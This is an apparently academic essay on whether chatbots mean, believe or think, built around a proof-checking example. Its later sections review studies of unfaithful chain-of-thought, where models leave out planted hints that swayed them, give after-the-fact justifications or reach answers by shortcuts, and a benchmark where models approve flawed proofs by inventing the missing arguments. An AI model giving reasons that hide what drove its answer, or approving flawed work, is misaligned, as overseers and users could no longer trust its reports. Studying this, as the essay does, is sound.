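
*Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory 2023) argues that most people who rely on chatbots are playing a game of make-believe, so they are not deluded even if the chatbots' sentences mean nothing. People plainly learn things from chatbots, yet all three of the common theories of meaning that the article begins with seem to make chatbot text meaningless. The first requires the right causal or social links between the speaker's words and the world, the second requires an intention to communicate, and the third requires the speaker to be following conventions that she could have broken.

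Mallory's solution comes from the philosopher Kendall Walton, who calls an object a prop if its real features determine what the players of a game should imagine. If children agree that the carpet is lava, the edge of the carpet determines where the lava stops. We can learn about the prop itself from some of these games. When we hear that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, we imagine a boot and learn where the town is.

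If talking to a chatbot is make-believe, the words "Line 2 fails because 12 is not prime" are a prop. The user imagines a marker who has read her proof, and the words on the screen determine what the marker objects to. She can learn from this that her proof is bad, much as she learns a sum from a pocket calculator. Mallory thinks we also make believe when we "ask" a calculator something, since it knows no more about numerals than a chatbot knows about English. We can trust the calculator's answers because they reliably match the correct ones. If the user tells a colleague that "the model says line 2 fails", her statement is literally false, but the colleague still gets the information.

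The main argument for make-believe is that delusion is a poor explanation of how people behave. Joseph Weizenbaum, who created ELIZA, reported that his secretary had watched him work on the program for months and still asked him to leave the room while she typed to it. He thought such programs could cause delusions in normal people. Mallory points out that if she had taken it for a person, she would have thought she was one of the first humans to meet a new form of life, and she might have worried about switching it off at night. She was more likely absorbed, as a theatregoer is when a character dies, and wanted privacy.

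This is a good reason to think that the secretary did not take ELIZA for a person. It does not show that a user who says "the model believes line 2 is false" is pretending, because she may mean it literally, as an interpretationist does, without thinking that the model is alive or conscious. Mallory also separates what a chatbot's text means from what its network represents. A parrot's brain can represent things even if the parrot's "speech" means nothing. So fictionalism could be right about "the model says" without settling whether it is right about "the model believes". The theory covers only the chatbots that existed in 2023, and Mallory allows that later systems might have intentions.

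### Words without intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, turn one of these theories of meaning into a direct argument.

1. Words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions and other attitudes.
2. Language models do not have those attitudes.
3. Therefore, what language models produce has no literal meaning.

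For the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a woman called Sita who says "A bat is stuck in the window". She means the animal, but everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and takes her to mean that. Most people would judge her statement false, so her intention helped to fix what "bat" meant. Likewise, a mathematician who writes "This is wrong" under the proof about 10 is right if she means the argument and mistaken if she means the conclusion. When a model prints the same words without intending anything, Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say that there is no fact about which of the two it has said.

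They extend the point to all words, since the same marks could belong to many possible languages and something has to tie them to English. They do not require speakers to think about this connection. Sita implicitly intends to talk about the animal if a thought containing her concept of that animal leads her to speak.

Their case for the second premise rests on how models work. A program splits text into tokens for efficiency, not by meaning, and gives "bat" the same code whether it refers to an animal or a piece of sports equipment. The network then works only with numbers. Networks of the same design can process proteins or brain scans, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye see nothing from which a network could learn that its numbers stand for language. Training rewards the network for predicting tokens, so if it intends anything, it intends to predict the next one. Because a program picks tokens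 partly at random, the same question can get contradictory answers, whereas Sita chooses among ways of saying one thing.

On this view, we can still learn from the text because we give it an "ersatz meaning". If an ant happened to leave a trail in the sand that looked like a sentence, we would read it as if a competent speaker had written it. We do the same with a chatbot's answers, choosing the reading likely to teach us most.

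### Borrowed meaning

Some philosophers think that words can get their meaning from the community they came from. Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and she repeats it to her teacher. Gödel proved it, and Lucy knows nothing else about Peano, but she has still said something false about Peano, because she got the name from people who used it for him. The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen argue that a model could acquire "Peano" in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with the philosopher Saul Kripke's point that someone who borrows a name must intend to use it as others do. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to his pet aardvark has not borrowed its reference.

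Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald explain in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* how text might have a borrowed meaning even if the machine that produces it intends nothing. A photocopy of a biography of Shakespeare is about Shakespeare, even though the photocopier has no intentions. A program that picks single words at random from a library also copies meaningful words, but any sentence they form is an accident, like sand that the wind has blown into letters. A program that copies a sentence and replaces the name in it might print "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, because the program reliably keeps the structure of the original.

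Lederman and Mahowald suggest that language models preserve a broader property they call intelligibility. A string is intelligible if someone could understand it by the conventions of the language. Models trained on intelligible text nearly always produce intelligible text, and a model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish. On this account, "line 2 fails because 221 is not prime" can be meaningful even if nobody has written it before.

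Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a network preserves statistics and not meaning. They imagine a community whose language has the grammar of English but quite different meanings. If its texts had the same statistics as ours, a network trained on them would have the same weights and print the same sentences. This is a serious problem for words like "bat", but less clearly one for arithmetic. If the community's texts contained all our calculations, proofs and counterexamples, they would have to be about something with much the same structure as the whole numbers, and a model that referred to that instead of the numbers would hardly have misunderstood line 2.

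Borrowing also has a limit, which Lederman and Mahowald point out themselves. They asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent a new name for that person and give some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but GPT-4 cannot have borrowed that reference from its training data if nobody in the data had used the name for him. Similarly, a model checking a proof might make up a name by writing "Call the smallest counterexample Ada", then add that Ada squared is 36.

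Lederman and Mahowald consider whether the reference could come from the intentions of the people who rate answers, the developers, the user who writes the prompt or the reader, and they find a problem with each. For example, if a program had put the prompt together by chance, there would be no intention behind it, but the answer would still seem to be about Robespierre. Readers are the most promising candidates, but if a frog's croak sounded like "rain" and came only on nights before wet days, listeners could learn about the weather from it and the croak would still not be a word. The problem disappears if models have intentions of their own, and Lederman and Mahowald count this as some evidence that models do, in the interpretationist sense. It is weak evidence against Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who can deny that "Marion Starlight" refers to anyone.

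A better reply uses Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own account of implicit intentions against the second premise. The network starts with the same numbers for "prime" every time, but its later layers combine them with information from the earlier words. The activations for "prime" in "12 is not prime" therefore differ from those in "the prime minister", and this difference could partly do what Sita's two concepts do. If an implicit intention is an internal representation that leads to the words, then altering activations and watching the output is a suitable way to look for one. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can still say that such a state represents tokens and not numbers, and the experiments so far do not rule that out. But their argument assumes that models lack the relevant attitudes, so it gives no independent reason to think that models lack attitudes such as belief.

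### Opinions with nothing behind them

Keith Frankish, another philosopher, thinks of a chatbot as playing a conversational game in which stating an opinion is one of the suitable moves it produces. It lacks other behaviour to anchor the opinion. If a mathematician says that line 2 is false, we expect her to leave it out of her own papers and to correct a student who relies on it. When a chatbot says so, the opinion may have no further effect once the user closes the window. The consistency that Smolin and Wilder found across bets and decisions does not fully answer this objection, because a hypothetical bet is also a move in the game.

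The objection has less force against a model that acts as well as talks. Suppose it is writing a program that needs to know whether n is a multiple of 12, and n² is already in memory. If the false theorem were true, the program could test n² instead, but this shortcut gives the wrong result for n = 6. If the model objects to line 2 in conversation and also avoids the shortcut in its code, its behavior supports its stated opinion. If it objects to line 2 and then uses the shortcut, Frankish's description fits it well. Only testing can show which a model does, and models could differ.

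### Has it learned "prime" or something else?

We usually find out what a checker understands by giving it examples. Call a number "quime" if it is below 10⁴⁰ and prime, or if it is 10⁴⁰ or more and odd. For divisors from 2 to 100, the correct answers are the same for "quime" as for "prime". The two concepts differ at 3¹⁰⁰ (about 5 × 10⁴⁷), which is odd but not prime. The proof fails for this divisor, since n = 3⁵⁰ is a counterexample, but a model that had learned "quime" would accept the proof. We could test the model on 3¹⁰⁰, but it might have learned a third concept that differs from "prime" only for even larger numbers.

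This is a version of the rule-following problem, which Kripke developed from Ludwig Wittgenstein's work. Kripke's example is "quus", an operation that matches addition on every sum anyone has worked out so far but differs on some others. In *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, Tanswell and Berg (2025) apply the problem to models that write proofs. Since a model learns from finitely many examples, it may have extended them in a way that no mathematician would. For example, it could have learned a version of addition on which 2 + 2 is 4 except on line 1,389 of a proof, where it is 5.

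They assume that language models do not follow rules, so their argument is not evidence for that claim. They ask whether we can know which concept a model has picked up. Greater reliability would not help, because any record of success is finite. They also point out that mathematicians want more than reliability. The Miller–Rabin test can show that a large number is prime with as small a chance of error as anyone likes, perhaps smaller than the chance of a slip in an ordinary proof, but mathematicians do not accept the result as a proof.

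Kripke's argument was originally about people, so the problem applies to human checkers too. Our mathematician has also judged only finitely many numbers, and everything she has said about primes may fit "quime". She can give the definition of a prime, but so can a model, and we can ask the same question about the word "divides" in the definition. The two are therefore in the same position in principle, but in practice we have better grounds for trusting her. People have similar brains and similar schooling, and mathematicians have corrected one another for centuries without finding a colleague who meant "quime". Models have no such history, and they sometimes fail in ways that people do not. This is a good reason for caution, but it is an ordinary inductive one, and a longer record could weaken it.

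Tanswell and Berg argue that having people or formal checkers go over a model's proofs would not restore proper mathematical justification. They think a model's proofs are harder to check than a person's, and for a long proof they may have a point. But their argument seems wrong for our example. Once the model has written "n = 6", the user can square 6, divide by 12 and see that the claim is false, whichever concept produced the suggestion. They discuss this property as "transferability", a term the philosopher Kenny Easwaran introduced. A proof is transferable if an expert becomes convinced just by considering its steps.

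The problem also leaves most of the belief unaffected. A model that rejects line 2 for 12 may believe that 12 is not prime or that it is not quime, but either way it believes that line 2 fails for 12. McCarthy's preference for economical accounts favours "prime", because the extra clause in "quime" explains nothing anyone has observed.

### Does a believer have to feel anything?

Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism about Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, compares beliefs to personality traits. To be an extravert is to act and react as extraverts do, whatever brain mechanism is responsible. On his version of dispositionalism, to have a belief is likewise to have certain dispositions, including dispositions to feel and to draw conclusions as well as to behave. Someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous will refuse to wear them, feel revolted at the sight of them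 and think less of a friend's taste for buying a pair. An alien with a completely different brain but the same dispositions would believe it too.

Our mathematician will object to line 2 if asked, infer that the proof for 18 fails, and perhaps feel a jolt when a student relies on the line. A model without experiences could object and draw the inference, but it could not feel the jolt. On Schwitzgebel's account, it would be at best an in-between case of a believer, however well it behaved. He argues that we ascribe beliefs partly because we care about what others think and feel inwardly, so a definition that left out inner experience would miss part of why we use the word.

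He also proposes a second word, "belief*", for the same pattern without the experiences. Most of his conditions for a language model match what people expect of the mathematician, such as answering consistently and not changing one's mind without new evidence. He adds that the model should rarely claim not to know.

In March 2025, he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then listed the elements in order and concluded that the answer was cobalt. He did not credit models of that time with beliefs* on such matters, but he thought they came close enough to having them on common knowledge, such as that Paris is the capital of France. The example is old, and newer models need testing.

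Schwitzgebel expects people to drop the asterisk from "belief*". If someone moves the pills while a hospital robot is away and the robot goes to the old drawer, everyone will say it thinks the pills are still there. "Belief" may then come to mean what "belief*" means now, and people who want to discuss consciousness will need other words. He also expects experts to disagree for a long time about which machines are conscious. On the present meaning of "belief", we could therefore know everything about how a model behaves and still not know whether it fully believes that line 2 is false.

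How much the missing experience matters depends on the belief. If a friend thinks my new dungarees are hideous, I care about what she feels when she sees them. If I ask whether a proof is sound, I have little reason to care whether line 2 feels wrong to the checker. Schwitzgebel grants that we often care more about behaviour than about inner life, so his reason for requiring experience is weakest for beliefs like the checker's. But someone who thinks all belief involves feeling won't be persuaded by what users care about.

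### If the checker never made a mistake

Even a checker that judged every proof correctly, however the user worded the question, and never contradicted itself could be open to Frankish's objection if it did nothing but talk. The objection would fail once the checker's programs and other work reflected the same opinions. Shanahan wants a system that the world can correct, so a flawless network with no tools would not satisfy him. A less accurate one that ran code and revised its verdicts in response to the results would come closer.

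If the checker never again gave two contradictory answers to one question, Hattiangadi and Schoubye's first premise would be unaffected, because it concerns intentions and not accuracy. Their second premise would be harder to defend, since they hold that implicit attitudes show in behaviour. Mallory's theory would also be harder to defend, though a user can play make-believe with a perfect calculator as easily as with a bad one.

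Tanswell and Berg designed their argument to apply even if the checker performs perfectly, and it does, but it would leave us unsure only of exactly what the checker believed. The requirement of conscious experience also applies however well the checker performs, and it bears directly on whether the checker believes anything. Even so, on Schwitzgebel's version of the requirement, "it believes line 2 is false" would not be plainly untrue of a checker that felt nothing, because the checker would have a large part of what the word "believes" requires and lack the rest.

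## Whether the written reasoning produces the verdict

Saying that a model "thought about the proof and saw that it fails" describes a process as well as a belief. Users usually judge that process from the model's written reasoning, but different processes can produce the same text. Suppose two models write that line 2 needs a prime, give the counterexample n = 6 and end with "incorrect". The first model had no settled verdict until it reached the counterexample. The second was going to answer "incorrect" before it wrote anything, perhaps because the short proofs that users paste in usually contain a mistake, and it then wrote the sort of reasons that normally come before that answer. Both may believe that the proof is wrong, but only the first reached that belief through the reasoning it wrote.

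Researchers call written reasoning faithful if its steps correspond to the reasoning the model actually used. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) gives roughly this definition. Being faithful is different from having an effect on the answer. *Post hoc reasoning in chain of thought* describes an excellent maths student who knows the answer to an exam problem on sight and writes out the derivation anyway. Her derivation does not produce her answer, though it may be a fair account of why the answer is right. Words can also help for reasons unrelated to their meaning, as when someone mutters to jog her memory. So we can say that a model thought its way to the verdict in writing only if the verdict depends on the steps, and specifically on their content.

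### Tampering with the reasoning

A researcher can stop a model halfway through its reasoning, edit what it has written and let it continue from the edited text. Lanham, Chen and colleagues edited the reasoning of Claude models in this way in *Measuring faithfulness in chain of thought reasoning*, and later studies have added other kinds of edits. The main ones, applied to our proof, are as follows.

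| Change | With the proof | Verdict stays the same | Verdict changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the reasoning short | Stop before n = 6 and ask for a verdict | The model did not need the counterexample | The missing steps mattered |
| Insert an error | In the sound version, add "7 is not prime" | The model ignored the sentence or corrected it | The sentence affected the verdict |
| Replace the text | Put dots where the steps were | The model did not need the content | The steps mattered |
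| Reword it | Keep every step but change the phrasing | The meaning was enough, or the text was idle | The exact wording had some effect |
| Plant a hint | Add "A professor thinks this proof is correct" | The hint did not move the model | The hint moved it, and the reasoning should mention the professor |

An unchanged verdict is harder to interpret than a changed one. If a researcher edits "36 = 3·12" to "38 = 3·12" and the model still answers "incorrect", it may have settled on that answer before writing the reasoning, relied on the earlier sentence about primes, or detected the error. Letting the model continue writing helps, because it may add that 6² is 36, which would suggest that it detected the error.

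*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites Parcalabescu and Frank's remark that faithfulness tests can be seen as measuring whether a model's outputs are consistent, rather than how the model works inside. That is fair for tests that only compare one answer with another. But if a researcher changes only the written reasoning and the verdict changes, the reasoning has affected the verdict, even if nobody knows how.

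The proof about 12 is also rather easy for these tests, since a strong model may need no written steps. A harder version uses the divisor 10,403 and the corrected line 2, which applies only to primes. The verdict then depends on whether 10,403 is prime. A checker who tries the primes in order finds that none of the 25 primes from 2 to 97 divides it, and then that 10,403 = 101·103. Just before that last division, the evidence favours passing the proof.

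### When the answer settles

Sondej, Kašpárek and colleagues (2025), in *How LLM Beliefs Change During Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, studied how a model's beliefs change while it solves a logical problem, and which parts of the reasoning influence the answer rather than just sounding plausible. *Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought* describes how they cut the reasoning off partway and asked the model how confident it was in the final answer. With 10,403, we would expect its confidence that the proof is sound to rise as each division fails, then fall sharply at 101. If it was already sure of "incorrect" at the first division, the search was for show, or at least unnecessary. The method relies on the model to report its confidence honestly.

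In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut off a model's reasoning after each sentence, made it answer immediately, and recorded the probability of its answer, rather than asking it for a report. They tested three models on two sets of competition mathematics, a set of logic puzzles and a set of graduate-level science questions. The answer usually arrived suddenly. For gpt-oss-20b on one of the mathematics sets, the largest jump in confidence from a single sentence was typically 4.6 times the next largest. They call the sentence with the largest jump the commitment boundary. Gemma-4-26B often reached it after 13–23% of its reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b after 43–68%.

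Before that point, models quite often held a different answer with some confidence and then dropped it, as a checker of 10,403 might provisionally pass the proof after trying 97. Reasoning with such provisional answers averaged 688 tokens, against 306 for reasoning without them. When gpt-oss-20b tackled the same mathematics problem several times, it tended to go through the same provisional answers. This looks much like working something out. But Scalena and colleagues kept only cases in which reasoning had made the model much more confident, and left out those it got right without reasoning. Their results therefore show where the useful part of the reasoning lies, but not how often none of it is useful.

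They describe everything after the boundary as "epiphenomenal", meaning it has little or no effect on the answer, even though it often contains phrases of doubt and rechecking. To test this, they randomly altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning on a harder set of competition problems. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the boundary, the model kept its original answer in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they changed 20% of the numbers after it. When they changed half the numbers, the figures were 27% and 72%.

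The comparison favours their conclusion somewhat, because the model still had the intact first part of its reasoning when they altered the second. The answer stayed the same in 72% of those runs, so the later text did change it in the other 28%. A mathematician who has found n = 6 may square it again to be safe. The second calculation doesn't change her verdict, but we would not call it a pretence, because a different result would have changed her mind. A recheck is idle only if no result could have changed the verdict, and removing the recheck does not test that.

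Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tested when a model had settled on an answer by forcing it to reply early and by training probes on its activations. They compared both with a second language model that was given only the written reasoning and identified which answer, if any, it had reached so far. On a broad quiz that mostly tests recall, the probes and forced replies were accurate long before the second model could identify the answer from the text. When DeepSeek-R1 was asked what "New World Order" meant, it wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times, though the probe had put over 90% on its eventual answer from the start. On a question about Python, by contrast, the probe first gave the highest probability to the answer that suits Python 2, and it switched at about the point where the model wrote that Python 3 treats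 the case differently.

Harder questions narrowed the gap between the probe and the reader. For each stretch of reasoning, Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the accuracy gained by the probe and by the reader, so 0 means that the text and the internal answer improve together. Between the quiz and the graduate-level science questions, the difference fell from 0.417 to 0.012 for DeepSeek-R1 and from 0.435 to 0.227 for GPT-OSS 120B. Difficulty therefore matters a great deal for DeepSeek-R1 and about half as much for GPT-OSS 120B. Scalena and colleagues think the model family matters more than the difficulty, and these figures are consistent with both having an effect.

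Phrases such as "wait" or "let me reconsider" carried some information. In 215 of 522 quiz answers, the probe started at 90% confidence or higher and never fell below that. These answers contained 0.020 changes of direction per step, compared with 0.045 in the rest. The difference suggests that the doubt is often real, but Boppana and colleagues overstate it when they write that changes of direction occur "almost exclusively" where the probe shows a large shift. They also found that the probe sometimes shifted before the words did and sometimes afterwards.

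*Exploring belief states in LLM chains of thought* reached nearly the opposite conclusion about Gemma 3 27B. The model's reasoning averaged 260 tokens. Probes fitted to 500 two-option questions did little better than chance until the last 40 tokens, and matched the model's own accuracy only in the last ten. The author infers that the model uses its text as a scratchpad and works out the answer at the end. But these probes read one token at a time, and Boppana and colleagues also got near-chance results with such probes. They succeeded only with probes that combine activations from many tokens, so an answer may be present long before a single-token probe can detect it.

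A model's verdict can be predictable before the model has reached it. *Measuring beliefs of language models during chain of thought* tests predictability by restarting the model ten times from the end of each sentence in a piece of reasoning and counting how often it reaches the original answer. If all ten continuations reject the proof about 10,403 from the first sentence on, the verdict was predictable from that point. But the model may not have reached it by then, because each continuation may have found the factor 101 for itself.

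Restarting a model in this way can also show where its reasoning went wrong. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) reports that on competition mathematics, the chance of reaching the right answer can stay level for long stretches or drop sharply as the reasoning proceeds, often when the model follows an approach that looks promising but fails. If a line of text can lower the model's chance of success, that text affects the model's answer.

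The evidence that models decide before they reason is strongest for easier tasks. On the same quiz questions, Boppana and colleagues could read off the eventual answer earlier in larger models than in smaller ones, which needed more reasoning to reach it. But small models can decide early too. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that replacing the reasoning with dots changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of 20 pairings of a model with a set of questions. The largest exception was Gemma 2 9B on questions about sport, at 52%. When the researchers substituted reasons for the opposite answer, they could often get the model to switch. They conclude that the answer forms before the reasoning but can still change.

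They also pushed the models' activations towards the other answer. In one case, Qwen 2.5 1.5B correctly wrote that the jeep was older than the wagon and the sports car older than the jeep, then accepted that the sports car was the newest. A model that wrote "12 does not divide 6, so the proof is correct" would be doing the same. A reader could see from the text that its verdict did not come from the steps. This is harder to detect when a verdict fixed in advance happens to agree with the reasons.

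### Whether the model mentions what moved it

Cutting or editing the written reasoning shows whether it affects the answer, and planting a hint in the question can show whether something missing from the reasoning also does. *Reasoning for No Reason* describes an experiment in which Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it. When a model switched to that answer, its reasoning often did not mention the hint.

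The rates vary widely between models. For a professor's supposed opinion, *Inference-Time-Compute* gives 54% for a Gemini model trained to reason at length and 14% for an ordinary Gemini model. Across seven kinds of cue, ordinary models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet often scored close to 0%. *Lie to Me* (2026) points out that faithfulness depends on how the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning interact. A rate found with one set of questions may therefore not hold for another. These models all date from 2025 or earlier.

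In our example, the professor's remark might lead a model to accept the argument about 12 and write that line 2 is "a standard fact about divisibility". That would poorly explain the verdict, since the model would have objected without the remark. But the remark may have made the model write the false sentence, and the false sentence may then have produced the verdict. A model can leave out the first cause of its verdict and still depend on every step it writes. We could test whether the sentence mattered here by changing it back to "line 2 needs a prime" and checking whether the verdict changes.

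A model's stated reasons can differ from what caused its answer even when no one has planted a hint. Researchers test for this by asking a model two opposite questions and checking whether it gives the same answer to both, with a different justification each time. A model might answer "yes" to "Is this proof correct?" because the lines follow in order, and "yes" to "Is this proof incorrect?" because 12 is not prime. The form of the question probably influenced at least one of those answers more than the stated reason did. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* reports that models trained to reason are more faithful than others on ordinary questions, but still not entirely faithful.

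In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) study choices between two options that differ in several graded attributes. They ask whether the attribute a model names as most important fits a systematic pattern in its choices. A similar test could give a model pairs of student proofs that differ in length, notation and the soundness of line 2. If the model says that soundness mattered most but usually prefers the longer proof, we should rely on its choices rather than its explanation to judge what mattered most.

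*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compares the reasoning of models that gave opposite answers to the same question under two conditions. In 71 such pairs, the two pieces of reasoning were 96% as similar as in pairs that led to the same answer. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning clearly changed along with its answer, though two of the others had six pairs or fewer. The result is only weak evidence that the reasoning had little to do with the answers, because similar wording is a crude guide to content. Two pieces of reasoning about our proof could be identical except that one contains "12 is prime" and the other "12 is not prime", and that one word would account for the opposite verdicts.

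### Right answers by shortcuts

A model's steps may produce its verdict without being the reasoning a reader sees in them. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes a dispute about this. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute has found that reasoning models can do very well on carefully designed visual puzzles by using surface-level shortcuts. A checker could do the same with our proof. Its written reasoning could mention primes every time, even if it simply rejected every version with an even divisor. It would then be right about 12, 18, 10 and 7, and wrong about 2 and 9.

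Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University doubts that the text records any reasoning. He thinks that models perform "approximate retrieval", which falls between pattern matching and reasoning but is closer to pattern matching, and that the intermediate text, like mumbling, makes a useful continuation more likely. His laboratory replaced the correct reasoning texts for a formal task with incorrect or irrelevant ones, and performance did not suffer. Researchers at New York University had shown in 2024 that rows of dots could replace readable steps. Weiyan Shi and colleagues found that 30–60% of the steps that open reasoning models wrote for mathematics questions had minimal causal effect on the answer.

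These experiments show that readable steps are not always necessary, but not that a given model ignores what its steps mean. When Scalena and colleagues altered a fifth of the numbers in the useful part of gpt-oss-20b's reasoning, 39% of its answers changed, so the particular numbers mattered and dots would hardly have worked as well. In the results from Shi and colleagues, 40–70% of the steps likewise had more than minimal impact. Kambhampati could reply that altered numbers merely cause the model to retrieve a different answer. To answer him, we would want to check whether the new answer follows from the altered steps. If a researcher changes "10,403 = 101·103" to "101 does not divide 10,403" and the model then passes the proof, its verdict has changed in the way the argument requires, but if it starts giving random verdicts, the change has only confused it.

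Some of the best-known evidence on the sceptical side comes from *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), in which Apple researchers tracked how models worked through puzzles of adjustable difficulty. On simple puzzles, the models often found the solution early and then went on exploring wrong ones. On moderately hard puzzles, they tried wrong solutions first and usually found the right one later. Beyond a certain difficulty, they never found it, and often fixed on an early wrong answer. The pattern on moderately hard puzzles is what one would expect if the search helped the models find the solution. The collapse on the hardest puzzles shows that their ability has a limit, as a person's does, though usually at a different level of difficulty.

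Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the Apple results were wrong, that a training quirk in now-obsolete models had caused them, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards do not have the problem. As proof that the model reasons as a human would, he pointed to the reasoning behind the company's solution of the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. OpenAI released a summary of that reasoning, which two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their models' raw reasoning. A reader can use such a summary to check whether the mathematics is sound, but not whether each step led to the next. Checking that would require cutting or editing the original text and running the model again. Likewise, a user who reads a tidy account of why line 2 fails can check the argument, but not whether it produced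 the verdict.

Bubeck would rather ask what the models can do than how they do it, which is reasonable for a finished proof because other people can check it. The process matters more when nobody will check the next answer. A checker that uses the shortcut about even divisors makes no mistakes until it is given 9. *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* also cites the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who in 1976 criticised programmers for naming a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND". He advised them to call it "G0034" and see whether they could persuade anyone that it understood something. The label "thinking" on a panel in a chatbot's window should be tested the same way.

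### Reasons that people give afterwards

People also give reasons that did not affect their decisions. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected the evidence in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings, and strongly favoured the pair on the far right. When asked why, they talked about the quality of the stockings, and nobody mentioned the position. When the experimenters suggested that position had played a part, nearly everyone denied that it could have influenced them.

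An older experiment by Norman Maier, which Nisbett and Wilson discuss, resembles the test with a planted hint. People had to tie together two cords hanging from a ceiling, too far apart to reach at once. The solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it. Those who were stuck often solved the problem soon after Maier brushed against a cord and set it moving, but most did not mention this when he asked how they got the idea. One, a professor of psychology, reported an image of monkeys swinging through trees. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that when people explain their own behaviour, they often rely on general ideas about what is likely to cause it, much as an onlooker would.

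Critics accepted many of the findings but not the broad conclusion. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller argued in 1978 that psychologists should ask when people can report their mental processes accurately, rather than whether they can. A shopper who sees the stockings in only one arrangement has no way to discover that position matters. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people who think aloud during a task can give good evidence of what they are attending to. They also argued that answers to "Why did you do that?" afterwards often involve guesswork.

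A model's written reasoning resembles thinking aloud in that it comes before the verdict. That order doesn't show that the reasoning produced the verdict, because the results for easy questions show that the model may already have an answer when it starts writing. If a user asks "Why did you reject it?" after the verdict, the reply is an explanation given afterward, like the shopper's, and needs at least as much caution.

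Given these findings, we can still say that the shoppers thought the right-hand pair was better, but not that they chose it because of the knit. Similarly, the model that settled on "incorrect" in advance may still believe that the proof is wrong, but it did not reject the proof because it found n = 6. The human cases also show that an inaccurate report of a process does not rule out that the process was thinking, in a person or a model. The student who fell silent for thirty seconds over a faulty argument was thinking, however well or badly she could have described it. A model may likewise check a proof in its activations and leave the checking out of the text.

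But human error gives no positive reason to say that a model is thinking. Even without the student's explanation, we have reason to believe that she thought during her silence, partly because she changed her verdict after time and effort. For a model, the evidence has to come from the tests. It is fair to say that a model "worked out that the proof fails" if it no longer reaches that verdict when the decisive step is removed, and if a different result at that step would have led to a different verdict. We can hold people to the same standard. A mathematician checking 10,403 by hand probably needs her written divisions too, and if she wrongly notes that 101 does not divide it, she will accept the proof.

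## What tests of proof checking show about error, agreement and belief

A user who pastes in the proof about 12 and is wrongly told that it is correct usually can't edit the model's reasoning and run it again, so she has to guess why the model gave that verdict. The model may believe line 2, but it may also have answered more or less at random, deferred to her, or taken her message as a request to finish the proof. Benchmarks measure how often models get such verdicts wrong, and some of the results help to distinguish these explanations.

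### Grading olympiad proofs

Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, tested six models on proofs of olympiad-level problems. Two were large commercial models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and four were smaller open models from the GPT-OSS and Qwen3.5 families. Language models had written the proofs, and human experts had graded them, mostly on a scale from 0 to 7. Only a 7 counted as correct. A proof with one small gap could therefore count as flawed, and a model that passed it would have made only a minor mistake.

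The main score is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of sound proofs the model accepts and the share of flawed proofs it rejects. On our proofs for 12, 18, 10 and 7, the program that always prints "incorrect" has 75% ordinary accuracy but only 50% balanced accuracy, the same as guessing, because it rejects the one sound proof. Averaged over all the proofs and prompts, the models scored between 76.6% (Qwen3.5-35B) and 87.7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro).

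The smaller models did worse mainly because they passed more flawed proofs. On average, they missed flaws 13.3 percentage points more often than the large ones, while the two groups differed by only 1.1 points in how often they rejected sound proofs. Naik and colleagues read the replies that missed flaws and found two common patterns. In some, the model repeated the flawed step and approved it. In others, it made up the argument that the proof lacked and credited the proof with it. With 10, for example, a model might derive the conclusion from the fact that 2 and 5 both divide n, then pass a proof that contains no such argument.

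The wording of the request also mattered. A strict prompt asking for step-by-step checking lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by 27.3 points and generally made models reject sound proofs. Naik and colleagues suggest that models checking one step at a time may miss how the proof as a whole resolves an apparent problem. Or the prompt may have changed what "incorrect" meant. The sound version of our proof, with 7, uses the rule about primes without proving it. A grader who wants every step justified could reject that proof while believing every line of it. So if a verdict changes when the grading standard does, that is weak evidence that the belief has changed.

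### What three matching verdicts tell us

Naik and colleagues also gave each model the same prompt and proof three times and counted how often all three verdicts matched. The smaller models were up to about 25 points less consistent than the large ones, and every model became more consistent when it reasoned for longer. On one set of proofs, Qwen3.5-35B gave three matching verdicts 76.8% of the time.

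That percentage can hide very different behaviour. If a model rejects a proof with probability p on each independent run, the chance that three verdicts match is

p³ + (1 − p)³ = 1 − 3p(1 − p).

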